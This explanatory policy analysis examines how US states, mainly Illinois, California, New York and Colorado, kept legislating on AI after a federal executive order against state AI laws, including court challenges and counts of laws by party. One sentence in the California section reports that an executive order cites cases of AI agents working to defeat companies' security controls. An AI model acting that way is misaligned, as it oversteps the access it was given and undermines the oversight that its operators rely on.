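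Accounts also conflict on the dates. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the bill on 6 July 2026 at a ceremony in Chicago that Dougherty photographed, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July. Dougherty says the law takes effect on 1 January 2028, but all four law firms give 1 January 2027. From 2027, large developers must register with the state, which can charge them fees to cover the scheme's running costs. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

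### Why these states discounted the threats

California had the most to lose from the order, having passed more AI laws since 2016 than any other state. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) listed several recent ones that federal agencies might target. One bars AI companies from blaming the technology as a defense in court, and another requires them to disclose details of their training data. On the day of the signing, the Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) said the state's frontier AI law and child-safety rules were also under threat.

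Sponsors in these states said they went ahead because Congress had not acted. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois Senate, said the state was "not willing to wait for Congress". Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests". When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she presented it as building on California's law while the federal government lagged behind. Asked about Trump's threat, Edly-Allen told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent" (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*).

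Democratic politicians risked little by making such remarks, since few Democratic voters would punish defiance of Trump. Lawyers' doubts about the order's legality gave the remarks firmer support. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored SB 53, told Roll Call that California would fight any suit and that she had no indication the state would "allow its rights to be trampled".

California had the means to fight the Trump administration in court. Its legislature had authorized up to $25 million for such lawsuits. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report* (2026) counts 79 lawsuits that the state filed against the administration's actions between Trump's return to office and 30 July 2026. New York was the lead plaintiff in several of the joint suits the department describes.

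Two of the disputes show how those states had come to regard threats to federal money. On 5 January 2026, less than a month after the order, the administration froze more than $10 billion for childcare and family assistance in five states with Democratic governors, California, New York, Illinois, Minnesota and Colorado. California sued on 8 January and won a temporary restraining order the next day and a longer-lasting injunction by February. That month the administration cut public-health and transport money for the same states except New York, and California obtained another injunction on 12 March.

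The administration was clearly willing to withhold money from Democratic-led states, so their legislators had to take the threat in the AI order seriously. But the courts had quickly blocked both cuts, before Illinois passed its AI bill. The cuts also had nothing to do with AI, so legislators had little reason to think that dropping an AI bill would protect their other grants. Illinois had less reason to expect something in return for holding back than a Republican-led state on good terms with the White House.

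The department was reporting on its own work to the officials who help fund it, and both injunctions were preliminary. Neither injunction settles whether the administration may attach an AI condition to a grant. But they suggest that these states' confidence rested on recent experience, not just bravado.

The broadband money was a smaller worry. The Markup put California's potential share of BEAD at $1.8 billion, but in early December 2025, days before Trump signed the order, the state had committed much of it to projects that are expected to connect more than 300,000 people. The order did not threaten the money for those projects, which helps explain why Olle knew of no worry about BEAD in the state.

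### Industry as the bigger obstacle

Olle said in February that the technology industry, with its election spending, was a bigger obstacle to new AI laws in California than the White House. She had nevertheless been surprised by how easily SB 53 passed the legislature, given that technology executives "did not like" the restrictions. Her group campaigns for regulation, so she has an interest in portraying the industry as the opponent. But her claim is plausible, because a well-funded primary challenger may well worry a legislator who does not need Trump's support.

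OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois act, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the company still thought the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety. But Niedermeyer also saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks" that could set a national direction.

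Illinois lawmakers hoped for the same result. They estimated that the three states, with about 20% of the country's population, make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty. A company that writes a safety framework for that market is unlikely to use a different one, or none, in the rest of the country. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had created "essentially a national framework" without federal action.

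Two of the companies that the Illinois law regulates were content with a third state law as long as it resembled the first two. Their support complicates Trump's case for the order, which rested on the burden of fifty different sets of rules. It is weaker evidence of what smaller companies think, because the $500 million threshold exempts them from the main duties. The state laws also differ somewhat, and each new difference, such as the Illinois audit, strengthens the complaint about a patchwork.

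### How Illinois Republicans voted

Illinois's SB 315 had support from both parties. The House passed it unanimously, and in the Senate only five Republicans voted against it. Most Republican senators therefore did not oppose a frontier AI law of the kind that the president's staff had been lobbying against in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

The bill's content gave Republicans some reason to vote for it. Amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what the audit should cover and how to protect a company's confidential information. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, these changes answered concerns from Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. Because two leading developers favoured the bill, a Republican could also support it without appearing hostile to business.

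Democrats have large majorities in both chambers of the Illinois legislature and could have passed the bill alone, so a Republican vote for it did not change the outcome and was unlikely to prompt a call from the White House. In Utah, by contrast, the Republican House speaker and majority leader decided whether HB 286 got a vote, and the administration's objections reached them.

Rank-and-file Republicans in Utah and Illinois voted alike. The Utah committee that heard HB 286 backed it without dissent, and Illinois Republicans voted overwhelmingly for a similar text. The states differed in who controlled the legislative calendar. In Illinois, Democratic leaders did, and they had no reason to oblige Trump. In this comparison, party mattered more through control of the chamber than through the views of individual members.

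### What California did in autumn 2026

Newsom's last regular legislative session as governor ended with a series of new AI laws. On 9 September he signed two on auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Unlike Illinois, which requires developers to hire an auditor, California's two laws regulate the auditors themselves.

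OpenAI supported both bills, Xinhua reported. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. This resembles the order's argument against state laws, but Newsom signed the bills anyway. He also called for "robust, national regulations that match the urgency of this moment", as quoted in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

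On 18 September Newsom went further and issued an order. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites "inaction by Congress" and recent reports that people had tried to use AI products to make bioweapons and that AI agents had worked to defeat companies' security controls. It directs state agencies to develop new safety rules, including a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model. Newsom had vetoed that idea two years earlier as part of SB 1047, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Like Trump's order, Newsom's can direct officials but cannot do the work of a statute, so it cannot place duties on developers.

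The largest batch came on 30 September, the last day for Newsom to act on bills. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced laws that:

- forbid employers to rely only on AI when they fire or discipline someone;
- require employers to disclose when AI is the cause of a mass layoff;
- protect the right of doctors and other licensed providers to use their own judgement when AI tools assist in patient care;
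- prohibit people from deleting the digital watermarks that identify AI-generated material;
- require gene-synthesis companies to check their customers and what they order.

Newsom also vetoed two AI bills that unions wanted for health care workers. Federal pressure is an unlikely reason, because he approved other limits on medical AI the same day. He signed seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Union leaders had told him the bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign, and he had visited South Carolina, an early primary state, that month.

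The law on firing decisions allows a rough comparison of Newsom's choices before and after the order. In 2025, before the order, he vetoed an earlier "No Robo Bosses Act" (MultiState, *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*). In 2026, with the order in force, he signed a bill with the same aim. The texts were not identical, so he may have found the later one more workable. But if the order had made him more cautious, he would more likely have signed the first bill and vetoed the second. The unions' pressure and his own ambitions explain the change better, as a Democrat seeking the presidency has little to gain from appearing to obey Trump.

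He made a show of not obeying. An order he signed that day declared that California would keep calling artificial intelligence "Artificial Intelligence", and his statement said that "super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House".

Some of California's other steps were less likely to conflict with Trump's order. In March, the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) announced tougher privacy and security standards for AI companies that sell to the state. Trump's order exempts a state's own purchases of AI, so an announcement framed as defiance could still concern a subject that the administration had proposed to leave alone.

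### Connecticut and Massachusetts

Not every Democratic-led state passed a frontier law. Connecticut adopted only the part of the California and New York model that protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers. Brennen notes that the state did not require developers to assess risks, report incidents or submit to audits.

Fear of the administration poorly explains such a narrow step. The same year, Connecticut passed the strictest chatbot rule for minors of any state. It also required employers to tell workers and job applicants when they are dealing with an AI system, a requirement that does not fall under any exempted subject. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had threatened to veto a broader AI bill in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, so the state's reluctance to put heavy duties on AI companies predates the order.

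Massachusetts legislators introduced a frontier AI bill in 2025 that follows California's law, according to MultiState. In early July 2026, Brennen listed the state among those still considering proposals that would significantly extend frontier or chatbot regulation. The delay alone is weak evidence that the order had an effect, because many bills wait more than a year in a legislature whose leaders have other priorities.

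### Whether the order softened any of these laws

Newsom signed California's frontier AI law ten weeks before Trump issued the order, so the law could not have been a response to it. The law's milder terms followed Newsom's veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047, rather than pressure from Trump.

New York is the hardest case to judge, because Hochul was still negotiating over the RAISE Act in the weeks around the order. The agreement weakened the bill, for example by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The order may have helped those who wanted a milder law. But technology companies had been lobbying Hochul since the Legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and some companies and officials wanted New York's rules to be closer to California's regardless of the order. Hochul also could have vetoed the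 bill if she had wanted to give way to Trump, but she signed it within days of his threat.

Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 to state that private citizens could not sue under it and to postpone its main duties from 2027 to 2028. Like the late start date for Georgia's chatbot rules, the delay gives Congress more time to pass a national law. It also gives developers time to find auditors. The known requests for changes came from legislators, companies, a safety group and a state agency, not the White House. Lawmakers kept the audit despite TechNet's objections, which made the law stricter than either of the laws it was modeled on. Levi and colleagues note that the state enacted it "despite strong opposition by the Trump administration" to state laws on AI developers.

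The order could still have discouraged legislators from introducing some bills, which would leave no record. When Democratic-led states weakened frontier AI bills, the clearest pressure came from their own governors and from industry. The Justice Department is not known to have challenged any of the three frontier laws in court, so these states did not have to defend a law while deciding whether to keep it, unlike Colorado with its algorithmic discrimination law.

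## Colorado: a Democratic-led state that was taken to court and rewrote its law

Democrats control Colorado's government, as they do in the three states with frontier laws, but in May 2026 Colorado repealed and replaced the only state AI law that Trump's order names. Governor Jared Polis had wanted to change the law since he signed it in 2024, and he had published a draft of the replacement before anyone sued. He signed the replacement five weeks after xAI sued over the old law and twenty days after the Justice Department joined the case. On its own, that timing would suggest that the state gave way to federal pressure.

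### What the 2024 law required

Three Democrats sponsored Senate Bill 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act: Robert Rodriguez in the Senate, and Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel in the House. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls it the broadest law any state had passed on how businesses use AI to make important decisions.

The act applied to "high-risk" systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education or health care. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, both had to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) and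 Jenner & Block.

Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell people when a system helped decide something about them. Developers had to explain to deployers, the public and the attorney general how they tested for and reduced discrimination. A developer that met the act's specified requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, although the state could try to prove otherwise.

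The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" extended the definition to disparate impact, which requires no intent to discriminate. For example, a hiring program that marks down applicants with gaps in their work history might recommend 60 of every 100 men but only 40 of every 100 women, perhaps because more women stopped work to raise children. This would be a disparate impact even if the program was not designed to consider sex. American employment law has allowed disparate impact claims since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, though an employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it.

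Trump objected in the order that this part of the act may "force AI models to produce false results". That assumes the program's ranking was accurate before anyone adjusted it. But a ranking of job applicants only predicts how well they will work, and a program that stops penalizing career gaps might predict better. The objection is stronger where the unequal results reflect a real difference in what the system is supposed to measure.

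### Two years of doubts

Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 with a letter urging lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect on 1 February 2026, the National Law Review reported. Technology companies had also wanted changes from the start. Polis and Phil Weiser, the Democratic attorney general who would enforce the act, warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" of rules would make it hard to build a strong technology sector. Trump later gave much the same reason for his order.

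Lawmakers tried to amend the act but could agree only to postpone it, and in August 2025 they moved its start to 30 June 2026. Polis then formed a working group to find a compromise. Both steps came before Trump signed the order. Loren Furman, who spoke for business in the working group's talks, said in February that the order had received little attention.

The governor released the resulting draft in March 2026. It would have removed the requirements for bias audits and detailed plans to reduce discrimination, and relied mainly on notices to the people affected. The developer would be liable for a discriminatory result if the deployer had used the system as designed, and the deployer would be liable if it had modified the system or used it in a way the developer did not intend.

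Polis's office said industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the draft. Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original act, was also fairly positive, telling Axios Denver that the group was "attempting to keep the important parts of the policy", according to Rocky Mountain Voice.

### xAI's suit and the agreed pause

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Denver. Its complaint relied on four parts of the Constitution:

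- **Free speech.** xAI said it would have to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to express Colorado's views on fairness, and that the disclosure rules forced it to speak.
- **Interstate commerce.** The act could reach a system built and used elsewhere if it affected a single Colorado resident.
- **Due process.** Terms such as "reasonable care" and "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague for a company to know what it had to do.
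- **Equal protection.** The act exempted some efforts to increase diversity, which xAI said wrote racial preferences into law.

The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge on 24 April and made only the equal protection argument. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

The department could join the case without the order because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as having general public importance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the acting attorney general certified the case, Weiser did not object, and the judge let the department in that day. Suing alone would have been riskier because a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. City of Philadelphia*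 (1980) that the government has no general right to sue over violations of the Fourteenth Amendment, which contains the equal protection guarantee. That ruling does not bind courts in Colorado, but it may be one reason the department joined a company's case.

Also on 24 April, the parties asked the court to suspend the case because the legislature might soon change the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed three days later. His order bars Weiser from penalizing or investigating any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The pause on enforcement is not limited to xAI and also covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session.

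Furman had expected Weiser to fight a federal suit, but Weiser had little reason to defend this law. He had doubts about it himself, and legislators were already negotiating a replacement.

### The equal protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause restricts a state's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race and sex. The department's main claim was that the act compelled companies to discriminate. Applied to the hiring program, the argument runs as follows:

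1. An AI system will inevitably produce some unequal results between groups, even if nobody intends them.
2. The act exposed companies to liability for those results without any court having found discrimination.
3. To protect itself, a company would track its results by sex and adjust the program until the gap closed.
4. Jobs are limited, so moving some women up the ranking for being women moves some men down it.
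5. The state would therefore be pushing companies to treat individuals differently because of their sex, which the Constitution forbids without a strong justification.

This argument has some support in Supreme Court opinions. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few black candidates had scored well. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection.

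Colorado has not answered the department in court, because the pause suspended its deadline. Its best reply is that the act required reasonable care, not equal results. A gap in results between men and women would not by itself have broken the law, and a developer that had done what the act required would have had a presumption in its favour. The act also covered only "unlawful" impact, so an employer could still have tried to show that a practice was necessary.

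A company could also have closed the gap without favouring either sex, by no longer counting career breaks against any applicant. Finally, the department's reasoning would also threaten federal employment law, which makes companies liable for disparate impact too. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act, though it warned that a statistical gap alone should not be enough to win one.

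The department had a stronger case against the diversity exemption. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded a company's use of AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department (2026) called this an "explicit carveout" for discriminatory algorithms. A company might have used the exemption to show a job advertisement only to people of one race, and courts have become much less willing to accept diversity as a justification since the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard in 2023. Colorado could have replied that recruiting more applicants is different from choosing among them, and that other discrimination laws would still apply. A judge who sided with the department could also have struck down only the exemption and left the rest of the act in force.

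In its complaint, the department also argued on policy grounds that the act endangered America's position as "the global AI leader" and would burden small businesses and start-ups most, according to Prentzel (2026), in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI*.

### What the replacement dropped and kept

Rodriguez and other Democratic leaders introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported "broad bipartisan support" for the bill, whose sponsors included a Republican senator, Mark Baisley.

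The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removes the provisions that the Justice Department attacked:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessments by deployers | Yes | No |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |
| Notice that a system helps make a decision | Yes | Yes |
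| Documents from developers to deployers | Yes | Yes |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Most of the new act concerns people affected by decisions that software helps make. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must disclose this beforehand, which it can do with a prominent notice or link. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask a human to reconsider. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and must not simply default to its output. However, the employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

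The act does not require anyone to look for discrimination. The employer in the earlier example could use its hiring program for years without comparing the program's results for men and women. A woman who suspected discrimination would have to rely on Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, which the new act leaves in place. Those laws would determine whether she could win by showing disparate impact alone.

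If she wins, the act divides liability between the developer and the employer according to their fault. The developer is liable only if the employer used the program in a way the developer had intended or marketed. These rules closely follow the March draft. Neither company can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other, and Holland & Knight (2026) told businesses that this change demanded an "immediate review" of their contracts with AI suppliers.

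The act also treats insurers that fall under Colorado's existing rules on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business, and it exempts health-care organizations from most of its requirements except when they make employment decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

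### Why Colorado rewrote the law

Objections from within Colorado explain most of the change. Before xAI sued, the March draft had already dropped the bias audits, relied on notices and divided liability according to how a company used the system. Federal pressure isn't needed to explain the loss of the diversity exemption either, because the exemption had nothing to apply to once lawmakers removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

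The suit had more influence on timing. Lawmakers had previously failed to agree on a rewrite, and by 28 April, with about two weeks of the session left, nobody had introduced a bill. Titone told Bloomberg Government that the delay was "par for the course" with a complex subject and predicted a rewrite would pass before the old act took effect.

The pause made 30 June less urgent for lawmakers, because no company could be penalized that day. But it covered only a replacement passed in the 2026 session, which ended on 13 May. Without a new law by then, Weiser would have had to write rules for the 2024 act and then defend it and its diversity exemption in court. Rocky Mountain Voice concluded that 13 May had replaced 30 June as the date that mattered. The suit therefore gave lawmakers more to lose if they failed again, and may have helped to close a deal whose main terms were already written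 down.

The same year Colorado rewrote its AI law, it also passed a chatbot law that requires operators to estimate users' ages, so it did not retreat from AI regulation in general. The legislature changed only the law that the state's governor and attorney general had criticized for two years. Governor Polis shared much of Trump's dislike of separate state rules and had supported the moratorium in Congress. Those views set him apart from Newsom and Pritzker more than any federal threat did. Democratic control of the state government does little to explain what happened in Colorado, because the important disagreement was among Democrats.

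### The case since May

The court has not ruled on any of the claims. The docket to mid-November shows no activity since April except a lawyer's withdrawal in October. The new act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. If the final rules come that day, xAI will have until 29 January to ask for an injunction, and the state will have to wait for a ruling before it can punish new violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the start date. The act could also take effect on time but go unenforced for months.

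xAI and the department would have to revise their complaints, because both attack provisions that no longer exist. xAI may also struggle to show that the new act affects Grok. The act excludes general-purpose chatbots if their makers do not market them for consequential decisions and prohibit such use in their terms. xAI could probably keep Grok outside the law by meeting those conditions.

If the act does apply, xAI's best remaining argument may be that the developer disclosures compel speech. In a related case, xAI sued in December 2025 over a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block that law, and by late April 2026 the dispute was before an appeals court.

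### Other cases and the fate of similar laws

The Justice Department's only other known court filing over a state AI law is its August statement of interest on Minnesota's nudification ban. In it, the department warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

xAI lost the first round in Minnesota. On 4 September the trial judge, Donovan Frank, refused to block the ban, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the law's signing to sue. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on its free-speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The ruling gives other states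 some reason to worry about suits from companies. It says less about the federal threat, since the department had stayed neutral on blocking the ban.

The department's complaint in Colorado challenged the only law the order named and, as Barnes & Thornburg pointed out, cited the administration's AI policy. The Associated Press therefore understated what had happened when it reported in June that the White House had given no sign of acting on the order. The department's supporting role helps explain that report. It had joined a company's case under a civil rights law, and it did not answer when Axios asked whether the move was connected to the task force's work.

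Colorado's repeal removed the country's broadest law against algorithmic discrimination. Other states had rejected or narrowed this approach before Trump's order. Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and by that May Texas legislators had turned their own draft into a law based on intent to discriminate. Narrower rules survive in some Democratic-led states. In Illinois, for example, a law in effect since 1 January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants.

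## Counts of AI laws by party control

Reporters wrote about Utah, Florida and Colorado because events there were unusual, so a count of all fifty states gives a better idea of how common it was for states to hold back after the order, and whether Republican-led states did so more often. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, published the most useful count in July 2026. It covers AI laws enacted by 1 July, when most legislatures had finished for the year, and gives the total on the same date in 2025, before Trump issued the order.

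### Fewer states, nearly as many laws

States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, 10% fewer than the 121 a year earlier. Brennen separately counts 28 laws on data centres, one more than the year before. The number of states passing AI laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, but the states that did legislate passed an average of 3.8 laws each, up from 3.1.

Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump's push to stop patchwork* concluded from these figures that Trump's efforts had probably changed the types of bills states passed but had done little to limit the quantity. That fairly describes the number of laws, but the number of states passing them fell by a quarter.

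Part of that fall comes from legislative calendars. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Texas was among the 39 states in 2025, because Governor Abbott signed HB 149 that June. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) listed Nevada among the states with AI laws about to take effect. Montana and North Dakota very probably belonged to the 39 too, since 46 of the 50 states enacted an AI law at some point that year and both legislatures had finished by early May. If all four were among the 39, the calendar accounts for four states of the ten-state drop.

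Of the 21 states with no new AI law on 1 July, ten were still in session and may just have been late. Four had no regular session, and the remaining seven had finished their sessions without enacting any AI law.

The election year may also have slowed lawmaking. In late 2025, before Trump signed the order, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues noted in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* that some legislatures, such as those of Oregon and North Carolina, hold shorter sessions in even-numbered years, partly to give members time to campaign. They also predicted that Trump's opposition might lead some Republican-led states to slow their work on AI. The fall in the number of states is consistent with both explanations.

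### Republican and Democratic trifectas

By 1 July 2026, about 61% of Republican trifectas and 69% of Democratic ones had enacted an AI law that year, according to Brennen. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* lists 23 Republican trifectas, 16 Democratic ones and 11 states with divided government, and Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2025* has the same figures. The percentages therefore correspond to 14 Republican-led and 11 Democratic-led states, so four of the 29 states that had enacted a law had divided government.

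| Control of state government | States | With a new AI law by 1 July | Share | Share of states with a regular session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 23 | 14 | 61% | 70% |
| Democratic | 16 | 11 | 69% | 69% |
| Divided | 11 | 4 | 36% | 40% |

The gap between the parties is very small. If two more Republican-led states had passed a law, the Republican share would have been 16 of 23, or 70%, slightly above the Democratic share. If the 25 trifectas with laws were distributed at random among the 39, a gap at least this wide would appear about three times in four.

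Even this difference disappears when states with no regular session are excluded. Three of those four states, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, were Republican trifectas. Assuming none of the three passed an AI law in a special session, 14 of the other 20 Republican trifectas had passed one.

The July cut-off, however, excludes laws that some Democratic-led states enacted later. California had not yet enacted an AI law in 2026, but Newsom signed many in September. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a summary of a year-end review by the technology trade association CCIA, lists Californian laws on chatbots and on digital replicas (AI imitations of real people). Including California raises the Democratic share to at least 12 of 16, or 75%. Illinois would make it 13 if the frontier law Pritzker signed on 6 July was the state's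 first AI law of the year.

Some Republican-led states may also have acted after July, and the CCIA summary has no breakdown by party. With California included, Democrats lead by 14 percentage points if all Republican trifectas are counted, and by five if the three with no regular session are excluded.

States with divided government lagged well behind states under either party's full control in passing AI laws, perhaps partly because bills there need support from both parties. The July figure probably understates what this group eventually passed, since the legislatures of Pennsylvania and Michigan, two of the divided states, sit for most of the year. On this crude measure, whether one party controlled the whole government mattered more than which party it was.

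### The comparison by broadband money

If fear of losing BEAD money stopped states from legislating, states without new AI laws should tend to have more money at stake. They did on 1 July, when the 21 states without a new law had an average BEAD award of $920.9 million, compared with $742.2 million for the 29 states with one.

Brennen expected the comparison to change once California passed an AI law. The article gives new averages of $873.7 million for states with AI laws and $779.6 million for states without, which would reverse the comparison, but the two figures appear to be swapped.

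Moving California from one group to the other cannot change the total for all fifty states. The July averages give a total of $40.9 billion (29 times $742.2 million plus 21 times $920.9 million). The new averages give $41.8 billion as printed, but $40.9 billion if they are swapped. As printed, they would require California's award to be about $4.7 billion. If they are swapped, the award would be about $1.9 billion, close to the $1.8 billion that The Markup reported.

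Including California narrows the gap from $179 million to $94 million, but states that passed no AI law still had more BEAD money on average, as one would expect if the threat had worked.

That result depends heavily on Texas, which received $3.3 billion and had no regular session to pass a law in. Without Texas, the average for the states that passed no law falls to about $746 million, below the $780 million for those that did. Montana, Nevada and North Dakota also had no regular session, but they received smaller awards, so excluding them too would raise the average again.

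A comparison that changes direction with the choice of one or two states is poor evidence. Brennen also saw no "simple partisan or BEAD-driven pattern" in which states had acted. The averages cover each state's whole award, but the order threatened only the part left over after construction. Nor do the averages rule out an effect in a particular state, such as the one a Missouri senator reported.

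### Chatbot laws and shared sponsorship

By Brennen's count, eight Republican trifectas (35% of them) and six Democratic ones (38%) passed laws on companion or "similar" chatbots in the first half of 2026.

The match depends on what counts as similar. The stricter count by Tobey and colleagues halves the Republican figure, to 17% of trifectas. It also includes eight Democratic-led states. If those include California and New York, which acted in 2025, removing them leaves six, the same number as in Brennen's count. Republican-led states also passed chatbot laws in 2026, but about half of them passed laws that specialists in the subject leave off their lists.

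Brennen sees more "cross-partisan alignment" on AI in 2026 than in 2025. Legislators in both parties, mostly working separately, took up the same subjects: chatbots, AI in mental health care, professional licensing and sexual images made without consent. But the share of new AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. The share with primary sponsors (the legislators chiefly responsible for a bill) from both parties fell from 11% to 7%.

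Sponsorship is an imperfect measure of cooperation. It misses the unanimous support for Iowa's chatbot law, for example, because a committee sponsored the bill. Votes would be a better measure, but many bills pass almost unanimously because they are uncontroversial, so it is hard to tell agreement on AI from indifference to it.

### What counts as an AI law

Counts of state AI laws for 2025 vary widely. Brennen and colleagues counted 159. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, gave roughly 100 in 38 states. By late October, Transparency Coalition (2025), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, had found 73 in 27 states. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covered only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found that 20 had passed.

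The differences come mainly from definitions. MultiState counts bills that set up a study committee, fund AI education, or deal with driverless cars or facial recognition. The firm also sorted the 144 laws in its final 2025 tally by what they did, in MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*:

| Main effect of the law | Laws in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 |
| Places specific duties on private AI developers or users | 28 |
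| Requires nothing of anyone | 27 |
| Places duties only on government | 22 |

The order is mostly about laws that place specific duties on companies that develop or use AI, and only about a fifth of the laws counted did so. The rest would have given the administration little to object to. Trump signed a federal law in 2025 against sexual deepfakes made without consent, so a state that passed a similar law was not defying him. A state whose only AI law set up a study committee also counts toward the total in the same way as New York does with its RAISE Act.

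NYU's centre presumably used the same definition in both years, so the fall from 39 states to 29 between one July and the next is probably real. But the total cannot show whether the states that dropped out had given up a serious attempt to regulate AI companies or had not needed another deepfake law.

### Bills that were weak, weakened or never filed

A total gives every law equal weight. The three frontier laws, all from Democratic trifectas, matter far more to the dispute with Trump than dozens of others, but they hardly affect the comparison of 61% with 69%. Illinois's law came too late to be included in the July total.

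Some new AI laws weakened regulation or added none. Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions replaced a much stricter law. Tennessee's Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act only commissions a study, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Measuring the order's influence by counting laws would wrongly treat both as signs that states were pressing ahead.

Bills that legislators decided not to file are even harder to detect, but early filings suggest that the order did not stop Republican legislators from proposing AI laws. LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) reports that legislators in 19 states had filed more than 150 AI bills for the new sessions by 13 January 2026. Among the states it singles out, Republican-led Missouri had the most, with 26, followed by Republican-led Florida with 14, Washington with seven and New York with six.

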